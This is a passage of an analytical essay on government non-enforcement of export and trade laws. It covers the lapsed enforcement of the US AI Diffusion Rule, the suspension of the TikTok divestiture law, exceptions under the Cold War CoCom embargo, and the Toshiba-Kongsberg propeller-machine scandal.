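Warren had the decision printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. When an agency has failed to submit a rule, the Senate has treated the printing of such an opinion as starting the period for a disapproval resolution. Enacting a resolution would have required President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Even then, BIS could have kept declining cases individually, because the CRA does not cover case-by-case decisions.

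In July Warren tried another route, demanding documents by 7 August about gaps that non-enforcement had opened in the chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). ECRA entitles both the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committee to information that BIS has obtained under the export regulations. The request needed no vote, so the majority could not block it.

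BIS did follow the procedure when it stayed the affiliates rule, submitting the stay to Congress. In March 2026, Warren and ten other senators introduced *S.J. Res. 112* (2026) to overturn the stay. The resolution reached the Senate's calendar, and BIS extended the stay eight months later. Submission gave opponents a definite act to vote against, which the press release had not, but they still lacked a majority.

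### The TikTok law

Commerce could lawfully have removed the AI Diffusion Rule because it had written the rule. The law on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, is a harder case because a President cannot repeal an act of Congress. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025 unless its owner, ByteDance, gave up control. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per American user, or about $850 billion for an app with 170 million of them. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law against a free-speech challenge in *TikTok v. Garland*.

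On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the TikTok divestiture law for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if the President certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place, but Trump made no such certification. Further orders in April, June and September 2025 suspended enforcement until January 2026, when ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture whose investors include the software company Oracle.

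Trump's first order also told the Attorney General to write to the companies concerned. The Justice Department sent letters to Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, and released them in July 2025 after a Freedom of Information Act request. Besides promising not to enforce the law, the department told the companies that they had broken no law and incurred no liability, and it gave up any claims the government might have had against them for the period. Attorney General Pam Bondi justified this by citing the President's responsibility for national security and foreign affairs.

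Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores for more than three weeks after the first order. They restored it on 13 February, once they had assurances from Bondi. Their lawyers evidently thought that a letter addressed to the company protected it better than a public order addressed to the Attorney General.

Whether the letters would bind a later Attorney General is unsettled. The Attorney General can settle the government's legal claims, and a successor would find it awkward to sue on claims the department had expressly released. But a settlement normally resolves past conduct in return for something. The Justice Department received nothing for these releases, and the conduct they excused was ongoing and violated a statute. A court might see the letters as permission to break the law, which Congress had given the Attorney General no power to grant.

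Few people could have asked a court to settle the point. A rival app maker could claim to have lost users, but it would have been asking the court to order enforcement against Apple and Google, and the ruling on Texas and Louisiana is an obstacle to such a suit.

### How long the risk lasts

According to Pillsbury, the government has five years to act against a violation under ECRA, one year longer than a presidential term. A violation that officials ignore during one term therefore remains punishable for at least the first year of the next. Exporters were due to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. An unlicensed sale the next day could be penalized until May 2030, sixteen months after the next inauguration. If the same party kept the presidency for a second term, the deadline for violations from the first three years would pass before another party could take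 office.

The rescission of November 2026 does not by itself excuse earlier sales. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hark* (1944) that revoking a regulation does not prevent prosecution for violating it while it was in force. Firms under investigation also often agree to extend the five-year limitations period in the hope of lighter treatment.

Buyers are also exposed, because General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations forbids anyone to use, store, sell or service an item knowing that it was exported illegally. A data centre that received unlicensed chips in 2025 might commit new violations by running them, each with its own five-year limitation period. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they need not stop using or servicing such chips "until further notice". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced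 Computing Items* describes this as apparent relief from General Prohibition 10, and notes that BIS did not define who qualifies. BIS can also withdraw the relief at any time.

### Relying on an official promise

A firm that argues it trusted the government's word is making a reliance defence. American courts are most receptive to this defence when the officials responsible for a law had said the conduct was lawful. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the government prosecuted a company for discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Army engineers who administered the law had long interpreted it as covering only waste that obstructed navigation. The Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to try to prove that this interpretation had misled it.

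Chip exporters have a weaker reliance argument. Commerce told them that its staff would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and that a regulation formalising the rescission was still to come, but it never told them that unlicensed sales were lawful, so a careful reader would have known that the rule was still in force. Pillsbury thought that companies could arguably claim to have relied on the press release, but still advised them to keep checking transactions against the rule. Reliance is harder to claim for sales after May 2026, by which time GAO had publicly confirmed that the rule remained in effect.

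The defence would probably do more for a firm's executives than for the firm. Criminal charges require a wilful violation, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against a person who followed a public announcement, but BIS can impose civil fines without proving intent. A promise not to enforce would still count in the firm's favour when officials set the amount, and a later administration might decide that punishing people who believed its predecessor would be unfair, or look unfair. But courts have been very reluctant to hold the government to assurances that officials had no power to give, because officials could otherwise rewrite statutes by giving bad advice.

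Firms can also misjudge what a promise not to enforce covers. Since November 2023, the United States had required licences to sell these chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer's premises were. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide provision for the most powerful chips. An exporter who read the press release literally might have concluded that BIS had stopped enforcing the older requirement along with the new rule. BIS waited a year before stating that it had never stopped enforcing the older requirement. Then in November 2026 it made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access.

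### The constitutional dispute

Article II of the Constitution requires that the President "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Defenders of broad discretion argue that executing the law has always involved choosing which violations to pursue, because Congress forbids far more than any government could punish and sets the budget that limits enforcement. They prefer a published general policy to thousands of unexplained decisions by individual prosecutors, because it treats like cases alike and voters can judge it.

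Discretion can also protect liberty. Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, argued in *In re Aiken County* (2013) that a President may decline to prosecute people under a law the President thinks is unjust, much as a President may pardon them. On this view, a citizen loses their liberty only if Congress forbids the conduct and the executive also prosecutes. Discretion is broadest in foreign affairs, where enforcement against one company can disrupt a negotiation with another government.

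Opponents accept that officials must set priorities but deny that this justifies suspending a law. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal for the Crown to suspend laws without Parliament's consent, and the framers of the American Constitution knew that history. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court rejected the claim that the duty to see the laws faithfully executed "implies a power to forbid their execution". The law professor Zachary Price argued in *Enforcement Discretion and Executive Duty* (2014) that Presidents may decline to enforce a law in particular cases but need authority from Congress to license violations in advance or to suspend a law for a whole category of people. The pardon power supports Price's distinction, since a pardon can forgive only past offenses.

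Congress can override a President's veto, but it has no comparable way to override a President who signs or inherits a law and then tells everyone to ignore it. Even in the Texas case, which the executive won, the Supreme Court denied that it was recognising any "general constitutional authority to disregard statutes".

Whether non-enforcement is lawful depends largely on whether officials are short of resources or simply disagree with the law, and on whether they promise immunity beforehand. The TikTok orders are weak on both counts. Enforcement would have required few investigators, because everyone could see which companies were distributing the app. Congress had passed the law only nine months earlier and had specified how a President could delay it. The best defence of the orders is that they had end dates and gave time for a transfer of control that Congress wanted.

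Commerce has a better case over the AI Diffusion Rule, at least in substance. ECRA let the executive decide which chips needed a licence, so Commerce defied no instruction from Congress when it abandoned the rule. Its fault was procedural, because it stopped enforcing the rule without revoking it. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) that a regulation binds the executive until the executive revokes it. Revocation would also have made exporters' obligations clear and given Congress a rule to review.

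Congress could try to give the courts a larger role by naming who may sue when enforcement stops, as Kavanaugh suggested. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that such a statute might infringe the President's powers, and the justices took no position on whether it would work.

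## CoCom: exceptions and uneven national enforcement

A government that suspected its allies of neglecting the CoCom embargo could only raise the matter with them, whereas opponents of non-enforcement in Washington can go to a court, an auditor or a committee of Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that CoCom's founders had ever written their agreement down. Members agreed to follow licensing rules that they adopted unanimously, but they had no legal duty to do so, and CoCom could not punish a member that broke them.

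CoCom also lacked the staff to check on its members. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a secretariat of about a dozen people with a budget of roughly $500,000. In the early years, members largely trusted each other to enforce the controls. According to a 1955 American staff study, now in the CIA's online archive, CoCom at first gave "relatively minor attention" to how governments applied the lists.

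Members kept the lists and their decisions confidential, partly to avoid a public argument about the embargo. German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation. Outsiders could infer most of the lists from the national versions that some members published, but they could not see how strictly each member applied them.

The unanimity rule gave members a further reason to neglect controls, because one government could keep an item on the lists against the wishes of all the others. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) warned that this could leave members "giving lip service to controls that they no longer believe are tenable" and then undermining them through lax enforcement. It argued that CoCom should be able to drop items without unanimous consent.

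### How a member obtained an exception

Members could license the less sensitive goods, about half the industrial list, at their own discretion. For the rest, a government that supported an exporter's application sent a request to Paris, where national representatives met every week. The other members had 18 days to answer, plus an automatic two-week extension and any further extensions the requesting government allowed. Approval had to be unanimous and covered only that sale.

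A government that lost the vote could still go ahead by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members had done so about twelve times in thirty years. Far more often, governments kept awkward cases away from CoCom. Britain, for instance, first approached other governments directly about its proposal to sell Harrier jets to China.

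In another case, the Cyril Bath Company, an American maker of machine tools, lost a sale. According to Wrubel, the company asked in 1976 for permission to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed its mind because France could supply similar machines, and sent the case to CoCom. France had already exported such presses without asking CoCom. Because France never admitted this, CoCom turned the American request down, and the control stopped only the company whose government had followed the procedure.

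### Exceptions during détente

Exceptions grew quickly during détente, the easing of US-Soviet relations in the 1970s. Approved sales were worth $11 million in 1967, $62 million in 1970 and $214 million in 1977, more than a tenfold rise after inflation. Members approved roughly 500 requests a year from 1971 to 1973 and considerably more afterward, according to figures collected by the Office of Technology Assessment.

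| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | American share of requests | Value of approved sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 41% | $119 million |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 44% | $185 million |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 43% | $162 million |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 39% | $214 million |

The remaining requests were still pending or had been withdrawn. A separate count gives 886 approvals for 1977 and 1,035 for 1978, of which the United States had requested 500.

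The number of items under CoCom embargo fell only slightly between 1969 and 1976, while the value of exceptions rose from $19 million to $162 million. By one estimate, based on national lists and interviews, the embargo covered 156 items in 1969 and 149 in 1976. Members had made larger cuts earlier, reducing the number of items by more than a third in 1954 and again in 1958. Counting items is a crude measure, because members also rewrote the technical limits within each entry.

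Computers help explain the difference. By 1977 they made up well over half the value of exceptions. Members argued for about ten years over how powerful a computer had to be before they would deny it to the Soviet military, and settled the question only in the 1980s, when they took less powerful machines off the list. Computers had improved so fast that the old limits must have covered more and more ordinary machines, and exceptions let those sales continue while members disagreed about the rule. The drop in requests in 1976 fits this explanation, since members had just finished reviewing the lists and may have freed some goods that previously needed exceptions.

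The United States was CoCom's strictest member and objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977. It also made the most exception requests. American firms had more reason to apply because they were often the preferred or only suppliers of the computers that buyers wanted. Europeans suspected that Washington was delaying their sales to help its own exporters. The National Academies panel looked for evidence of this on its visits to Europe and Asia and found none. In *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of CoCom, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues that the embargo depended on American leadership and weakened in the 1970s when that leadership faltered.

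American conservatives blamed détente more broadly. The Heritage Foundation's *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow* argued that both the export statutes and their administration had become laxer to encourage trade. But *CoCom* (1991), an article in *The Transnational Lawyer*, puts the exceptions of 1971 to 1975 at $590 million, less than 1 per cent of the $86 billion that members exported to embargoed countries, and notes that exporters never used some of them. That comparison makes the exceptions look smaller than they were, because CoCom did not restrict most of the $86 billion in trade. It would be better to compare the exceptions with the sales that the embargo prevented, but nobody knows the value of those sales.

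### No exceptions

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of December 1979, the United States adopted a policy of "no exceptions" for embargoed goods going to the Soviet Union, and its allies acquiesced. The lists did not have to be amended. Since one objection could block a sale, a single government could end a decade of leniency almost at once. *National Security and Foreign Policy Export Controls* (1990), a paper by the consultants International Business-Government Counsellors for the National Academy of Sciences, describes the policy as a reaction to the invasion rather than a judgement that security required every objection.

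Rebuilding enforcement took longer. In July 1981 President Reagan persuaded the allies to hold CoCom's first ministerial meeting in 25 years, and they met in January 1982. Ministers called for national controls of "equal effectiveness", and further high-level meetings followed in 1983 and 1985. Members tightened some of their licensing and enforcement procedures, brought in military advisers, and added certain machine tools, robotics and chip-making equipment to the lists. By 1987 the National Academies considered CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect".

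The American veto stopped only the sales that governments reported. In 1981, while the no-exceptions policy was in force, Japanese and Norwegian firms began the illegal milling machine sales that caused the 1987 scandal. The allies also refused to follow Washington beyond what they had agreed in CoCom. When the United States tried in 1982 to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, the British government told John Brown Engineering not to comply (Hirsch 1987, *Export Control Policy*).

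Members could still seek exceptions for China, and in 1985 CoCom agreed to process these requests faster. By 1986 members could also sell some goods to China without CoCom's consent but could not sell them to the Soviet bloc on the same terms, according to Merrill's *Operation and Effects of U.S. Export Licensing for National Security Purposes*. In 1979 German officials had feared that CoCom might disintegrate if it treated China more favourably than the Soviet Union, but it survived the change.

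Congress wrote the no-exceptions policy into the Export Administration Act in 1985, citing the Soviet destruction of a Korean airliner two years earlier. After Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, the United States allowed exceptions again. According to International Business-Government Counsellors, the clause was still in the Act in August 1990. This resembles a silent reversal, but the clause declared a policy, subject to periodic review by the President, and did not itself prohibit any sale, so the executive probably had authority to change course.

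### How strictly members enforced the rules

The American government had far more people working on export licences than its allies. Wrubel counts 488 officials in the Commerce Department's licensing office in 1987, with more than a hundred others in the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Norway had six. Depending on the source, Japan had between 34 and about 40 before it expanded its staff that year. The Commerce Department had one licensing official for about every 500,000 Americans, Norway one for every 700,000 Norwegians and Japan one for every three million Japanese. Japan was the outlier by that measure, but Norway's six officials could hardly have included specialists in every controlled technology.

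The American figure also reflects a heavier workload. The United States required licences for much of its trade with friendly countries, and Merrill estimates that nearly 40 per cent of its manufactured exports in 1985 went out under licences that exporters had to apply for. It was also the only member to require foreign buyers to get its permission before reselling American goods. GAO reported in 1979 that other members thought this implied distrust of their own controls.

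Penalties and time limits for prosecution also differed between countries. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) describes the rules in the United States, Japan and Norway. After 1985 an American company faced a criminal fine of up to the greater of $1 million or five times the value of the exports, and prosecutors had five years to bring charges. In Japan the maximum penalty before the reforms of 1987 was three years in prison and a fine of three times the value of the exports. Norwegian prosecutors had only two years to act, which is short for an offence that exporters hide. American enforcement had also been weaker earlier in the decade, since Commerce agents gained the power to search and make arrests only in 1985.

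The number of cases each government brought would be a better guide to enforcement than staff or maximum sentences. But when the National Academies panel began its work, even information about members' formal requirements was "spotty", in Merrill's word. The panel had to commission the first published comparison of the main national systems in 1986. The ranking of strict and lax members therefore rests partly on what exporters and officials said about one another. American executives accused France, Japan and West Germany of evading the rules. French officials denied it and pointed to Britain. The Office of Technology Assessment described the evidence behind the American charges as usually circumstantial or anecdotal.

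Exporters' behaviour is indirect evidence of how strictly the controls were enforced. Applications for individual American licences rose by about 70 per cent between 1981 and the mid-1980s, and several firms told Merrill that tougher enforcement, especially a customs operation called Exodus, explained much of the increase. If they were right, many exporters had previously been shipping without licences they needed. Firms in other countries had less reason to be careful. According to the National Academies, when it was unclear whether CoCom controlled an item, American companies tended to ask or refuse the order, while foreign companies were more likely to ship.

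According to Wrubel, the US government knew about some of its allies' evasions but overlooked them until the scandal of 1987 because it feared breaking up CoCom. Its wish to preserve the embargo thus gave it a reason not to press for enforcement.

### Britain and the China differential

Britain took a more open course in 1957. During the Korean War, CoCom members had set up a separate committee to restrict trade with China, and for a time its controls were stricter than those on the Soviet Union, a gap called the China differential. British ministers came to regard the differential as pointless, since China could get many of the same goods through the Soviet bloc, and in 1956 Britain began to use exceptions for China more freely.

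In late May 1957, after members had failed to agree on a common position, the Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would apply the same controls to China as to the Soviet bloc. Other members followed, and the differential between the two sets of controls ended that year. The United States objected publicly to Britain's decision and kept its own, much broader embargo on China until the early 1970s.

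Britain's decision was general, deliberate and lasting, but public rather than silent. Exporters knew which sales had become lawful, and the US government knew what it was objecting to. Britain also continued to apply the rest of the embargo. The episode weakens the claim that CoCom could survive only if members hid their disagreements, although a smaller ally might have found it harder to defy the United States in public.

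### Were the exceptions silent reversals?

CoCom members chose to grant exceptions, and did so for years while the embargo stayed in force. It is less clear whether the exceptions were general enough to count as a silent reversal. In 1974 members approved 99 per cent of the requests they decided, but governments often did not submit requests that they expected to fail, and most successful requests were for low-performance computers with clearly civilian uses. Approval rates were also much lower by value. In 1976 members approved sales worth $162 million, while applicants withdrew requests worth $187 million.

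The embargo as a whole therefore remained in effect. The control on less powerful computers may have lapsed in practice before members removed them from the list in the 1980s, but this is conjecture because the totals do not separate those machines from others.

The governments that could veto exceptions knew about them, but they were hidden from the public. Even officials had trouble looking up earlier decisions, because CoCom had no computerised file of precedents. American voters could see little of the growth in exceptions until a 1977 law required the President to report on multilateral controls. The resulting report gave eleven years of totals at once.

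The Battle Act of 1951 shows that a government can waive a control openly. Under the act, countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states could lose American aid, but no President ever cut it off. Presidents instead certified that ending aid would harm American security, and the State Department reported the countries, products and values of the sales to Congress every year. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that this publicity might have deterred some allied sales.

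Unreported sales such as the French presses come closer to silent reversal. A government that knowingly allowed them was ignoring the embargo it had agreed to, and its allies and public had no record of the decision. But one sale does not establish a general policy, and secrecy would make such a policy hard to prove.

### Flexibility and the end of CoCom

Many officials and scholars thought CoCom lasted because it was a loose arrangement. Its informality did not threaten members' independence, and exceptions let a government make an important sale without repudiating the embargo. According to *CoCom* (1991), the arrangement became a binding treaty in practice because members, above all the United States, pressed one another to comply. German officials interviewed by the Office of Technology Assessment in Bonn thought CoCom necessary but wanted it reformed and made less cumbersome. French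 officials interviewed in Paris mostly thought it worked fairly well, but found its procedures burdensome and would have preferred general guidelines that left individual sales to each government. The testimony from both groups deserves some caution, since they also wanted more freedom to export.

The National Academies proposed a shorter list that members believed in and could enforce, which would have preserved the alliance with less reliance on exceptions. That seems the better design for a control meant to last, but the Americans usually wanted a longer list than their allies did, and the unanimity rule let them insist on it.

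Members ended CoCom openly. They cut its control lists in June 1990, as communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, then dissolved it in March 1994, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives members no veto over one another's sales, so each government now decides for itself on exports that once needed every member's consent.

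## The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

Most sales that exporters hid from CoCom left little evidence, but the Toshiba-Kongsberg case is well documented because a salesman informed on the firms and police in two countries then seized their files. Between 1981 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union eight machines for cutting ships' propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided four of them. MITI, Japan's trade ministry, licensed the exports on false information. When it heard that the information was false, it accepted Toshiba Machine's denials for more than a year.

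### The sales

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, and the propeller is one source of noise. The turning blades create bubbles, which collapse with a sound that carries far under water. John Walker, an American naval warrant officer who spied for the Soviet Union, had revealed that the United States was tracking Soviet submarines this way. Wrubel traces the Soviet search for better machine tools to his disclosure.

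The Soviet trade organisation Techmashimport made its first enquiry in October 1979, according to *The export and provision of machine parts and technology*, a case summary from Waseda University in Tokyo. It wanted machines that could control nine axes of movement at once, and so cut the complicated curves of a large blade. Its contact was Hitori Kumagai, the Moscow representative of Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm. The firm brought in Toshiba Machine, which agreed to sell four MBP-110 milling machines for about $17 million. Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a Norwegian study of the affair, describes them as two storeys high and able to make propellers up to 11 metres across. Japanese officials were already watching Wako Koeki because it traded with Vietnam, so C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export.

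The Soviet buyers insisted that Kongsberg supply the numerical controllers, the computers that guide the machines, and that the model be more capable than CoCom allowed. Kongsberg's data division, which had rarely made a profit and was in danger of closing, signed a contract worth about $2 million on 24 April 1981. Bernhard Green, the British manager who ran its sales to communist countries, later said that Kongsberg would have lost the order if it had followed the rules.

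At the time, CoCom let members sell controllers that moved two axes at once, or three with special permission. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was selling a two-axis controller. On 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to MITI to export a two-axis machine, the TDP 70/110, saying it was for an electricity utility in Leningrad. No MITI examiner questioned the application, although the company's sales brochures listed no such model. The omission was a weak warning sign, because manufacturers did make simplified versions for communist buyers, and Kongsberg had developed one itself.

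The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and early 1984. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* describes how the two companies altered them to a lower standard for shipment and Kongsberg employees then restored them in Leningrad. Customs officers in Japan and Norway relied on exporters' paperwork and could not check such equipment themselves. Engineers from the two companies made six trips to the Soviet Union over eighteen months to install the machines, and Soviet engineers made four to Japan.

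Toshiba Machine then sold the Soviet Union four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million, this time without Kongsberg. The company called them drilling machines, and MITI allowed their export in 1984.

### The letter and the denials

Kumagai lost his job at Wako Koeki and reportedly threatened to expose the first sale unless he was paid. He received no money, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom in Paris. Accounts of the discovery differ. The Monitor reported that he wrote to MITI, and Pentagon officials said they had worked out the sale from separate clues. By all of these accounts, MITI knew of the allegation by early 1986.

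An American intelligence analyst who worked on the case later published *The Toshiba Case* (1990) in the CIA's internal journal. The article includes a chronology of what American officials told Tokyo. Combined with the dates that Wicken and the Monitor give, it shows how often the Japanese government rejected the allegation.

| Date | What reached the Japanese government | Its response |
|---|---|---|
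| December 1985 to early 1986 | Kumagai's letter | MITI investigates, accepts Toshiba Machine's denial and closes the case |
| Early to mid-1986 | An American diplomatic protest based on initial intelligence | Denial |
| December 1986 | A visit by the Pentagon officials Fred Iklé and Stephen Bryen, with fuller intelligence | Rejection, based on information from Toshiba |
| January to March 1987 | American evidence, presented at a CoCom meeting in Paris | Denial |
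| March and April 1987 | Press reports and growing interest in Congress | MITI reopens its inquiry, and police raid the company |
| May to July 1987 | Evidence from the raid | Admission |

The Japanese government investigated the accusation against Toshiba by questioning the company itself. During MITI's first inquiry, Toshiba employees destroyed documents and lied, apparently with their president's approval. MITI's rules were partly to blame for this reliance on the company. According to State Department papers that the Office of Management and Budget circulated in 1987, MITI had to change its regulations that June before its inspectors could demand reports from anyone other than the suspected manufacturer or exporter. However, MITI could have called the police in 1986 and did not.

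Private pressure had not produced results, but publicity did. On 12 March 1987 Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had campaigned hardest for stricter controls, told Congress that two companies in allied countries had badly damaged American security. The *Washington Times* ran the story on 20 March. MITI questioned Toshiba Machine again, and the company replied with more false statements, stamped with its president's seal. On 30 April police raided fourteen of the company's offices and employees' homes and took away enough documents to fill two rooms. Employees soon began to confess.

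Norway acted faster than Japan. American officials raised the matter with its CoCom delegation on 26 and 27 January 1987. The trade ministry reviewed Kongsberg's licence applications and found no sign of a violation, because Kongsberg had lied in them. The prosecutor general ordered a police investigation on 27 February. Police went through the company's archives in late March and confirmed the American account within weeks. In Japan, too, officials had found nothing when they reread the paperwork, and police found the fraud quickly once they seized the company's records. Norway called in its police a month after the American report, whereas Japan took sixteen months after Kumagai's letter. This comparison slightly favours Norway, since the evidence it received in January 1987 was much stronger than one letter from a disgruntled salesman. Measured from Iklé's visit, the Japanese delay was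 about four months.

### Charges, sentences and time limits

Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives in late May 1987. By then the three-year statute of limitations on the sale of the eight machines had expired. Prosecutors could charge the company and the two men only with supplying parts and software after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

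On 22 March 1988, the Tokyo District Court found Toshiba Machine and two of its executives guilty in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988). It fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,700. The two machine sales had brought in nearly $28 million, about 1,800 times the fine, although the court could punish only the later and smaller supplies. According to WordDisk's *Toshiba Kongsberg scandal*, one executive received ten months in prison and the other a year, both suspended for three years.

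MITI's delay explains much of this leniency. When the ministry opened its first inquiry in early 1986, almost all the shipments were less than three years old. If it had referred the case to the police then, prosecutors could have charged the company over the machines themselves. By accepting a denial for long enough, a regulator can end the risk of prosecution without deciding to forgive the offence.

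The government imposed heavier penalties than the court. In May 1987 it barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with fourteen Soviet-bloc countries for a year, the longest ban the law then allowed. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) cites an estimate that this cost the company over $100 million, thousands of times the court's fine. The government also barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to the bloc for three months, although Toshiba's own inquiry concluded that the trading house had probably not known of the deception. Wako Koeki, which had known, received a warning letter. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, as did the two most senior executives of its parent, Toshiba Corporation, which denied any knowledge of the sales.

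In Norway, police charged Green in April 1987 with giving false information to the licensing authorities. They investigated eight people, but the two-year limit for export offences expired on 4 June, the day after they finished. According to Wicken, breaking CoCom's rules was not itself a crime in Norway. Prosecutors therefore had to show that a person had lied to the ministry, which made it hard to charge colleagues who knew of the sale but had signed nothing. By October, after a second round of investigation, police had charged three people.

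That second round showed that the Toshiba order was one of many. Police examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974 and concluded that 112 of the sales broke CoCom's rules. Wicken thinks this total exaggerates the harm. It includes 32 early units, which Kongsberg sold before CoCom settled whether the embargo covered them, and 55 three-axis units, for which governments commonly gave permission when companies asked. Wicken counts 17 as serious, including the four for Toshiba Machine.

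The Norwegian ministry had made the three-axis sales easy. In 1977 Kongsberg gave the ministry a list of products with a note that the embargo did not cover the NC2000, the company's new controller for communist markets. Later applications referred to the list without saying how many axes each unit controlled, though officials could have asked at any time in ten years.

### Reforms in Japan and Norway

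Japan's legislature passed amendments to the trade law on 4 September 1987. They settled MITI's authority over security exports and raised the maximum prison term to five years, which also lengthened the period for prosecution to five years. The maximum export ban rose from one year to three. According to Nomos Corporation's *Japan's Strategic Trade Controls*, the amendments also raised the maximum fine to five times the value of the shipment and made attempted violations an offence for the first time.

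MITI more than doubled its export-control staff, and a council of its senior officials began meeting weekly to review the most sensitive applications. Ministers also pressed exporters to set up internal checks. By about 1990 nearly 2,200 companies had done so, and MITI had approved nearly 700 of them. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and proposed a new law with a ten-year time limit and a maximum of five years in prison. It also planned to add four licensing officers and five to ten customs specialists.

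Japanese exporters noticed the stricter controls. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported in March 1988 that exports to the Soviet Union were down by about 20 per cent and that machinery sales had almost stopped in the second half of 1987. A months-long backlog of licence applications contributed to the decline. But MITI, whose main job was still to promote trade, kept control of the system. A senior Foreign Ministry official told the newspaper that MITI alone decided whether to consult his ministry on a case. American officials waited to see whether the new strictness would last.

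Japan enforced its export controls for at least the next two years. The National Academies Press lists a company that a Japanese court fined 200,000 yen in March 1989 for planning to ship personal computers and integrated circuits to North Korea, a prosecution that used the new offence of attempt. In November 1989 the Tokyo District Court fined another firm, Prometron, 5 million yen for sending hafnium wire worth 22 million yen to East Germany on twelve occasions, and sentenced its president to a two-year term with four years' probation. Prometron's fine was two and a half times Toshiba Machine's, though its goods were worth far less.

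### The American sanctions

Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol in the summer of 1987. The Senate voted 92 to 5 for Senator Jake Garn's proposal to bar imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg, including their parent companies, for two to five years. The ban could have cost Toshiba up to $4 billion a year in sales. American companies that depended on Toshiba's components, including IBM, Motorola and Hewlett-Packard, lobbied against the ban.

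The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. In its position papers, it argued that punishing allied companies would invite retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate in CoCom, just as Japan and Norway were tightening their laws. The administration also objected to a proposal that the United States restrict exports to any CoCom member whose enforcement fell below a defined standard. It argued that exporters could use a detailed standard as a guide to what they could get away with, so it was better to "keep precise standards vague and discretion maximal". This argument has some merit, since an exporter who does not know the limit may stay well within it. But Washington had had that discretion for decades and had used it to overlook its allies' evasions.

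In August 1987 American intelligence agencies found what *The Toshiba Case* calls strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation itself had been sending microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. If true, this destroyed the main argument against sanctions, that the parent company had known nothing. Japan promised a complete investigation and, within weeks, denied any wrongdoing. Many American officials wanted to believe the company, and an Assistant Secretary of Defense accused the CIA of convicting Toshiba in the press. Pressure on the agency to revise its assessment peaked in March 1988. The episode shows American officials, who had criticised Tokyo for ignoring evidence, treating further evidence as a nuisance once it threatened their own policy. It does not show that Toshiba was guilty, since others came away from the CIA's briefing genuinely unconvinced.

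*Special Japanese team probes illegal technology transfers* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1988) reported that Japanese ministers restated their objection to sanctions in April 1988 and complained that Congress was ignoring the reforms. That August, Congress passed and President Reagan signed the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act. The final sanctions were milder than Garn's. For three years they barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, which Norway had already closed, and stopped federal agencies from buying from the parent companies.

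### How much quieter the submarines became

Politicians in Washington claimed the machines had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter. Senator Jesse Helms said NATO could once hear the submarines from 200 miles away and now only from 10. One Pentagon official thought the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to recover. Estimates of the cost ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a reliable way to measure it.

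The best evidence for a large effect was a story about a single submarine. American submarines had followed a noisy Soviet vessel into port, and when it later came out, it was much quieter. A new propeller could explain the change, but so could other work in the yard.

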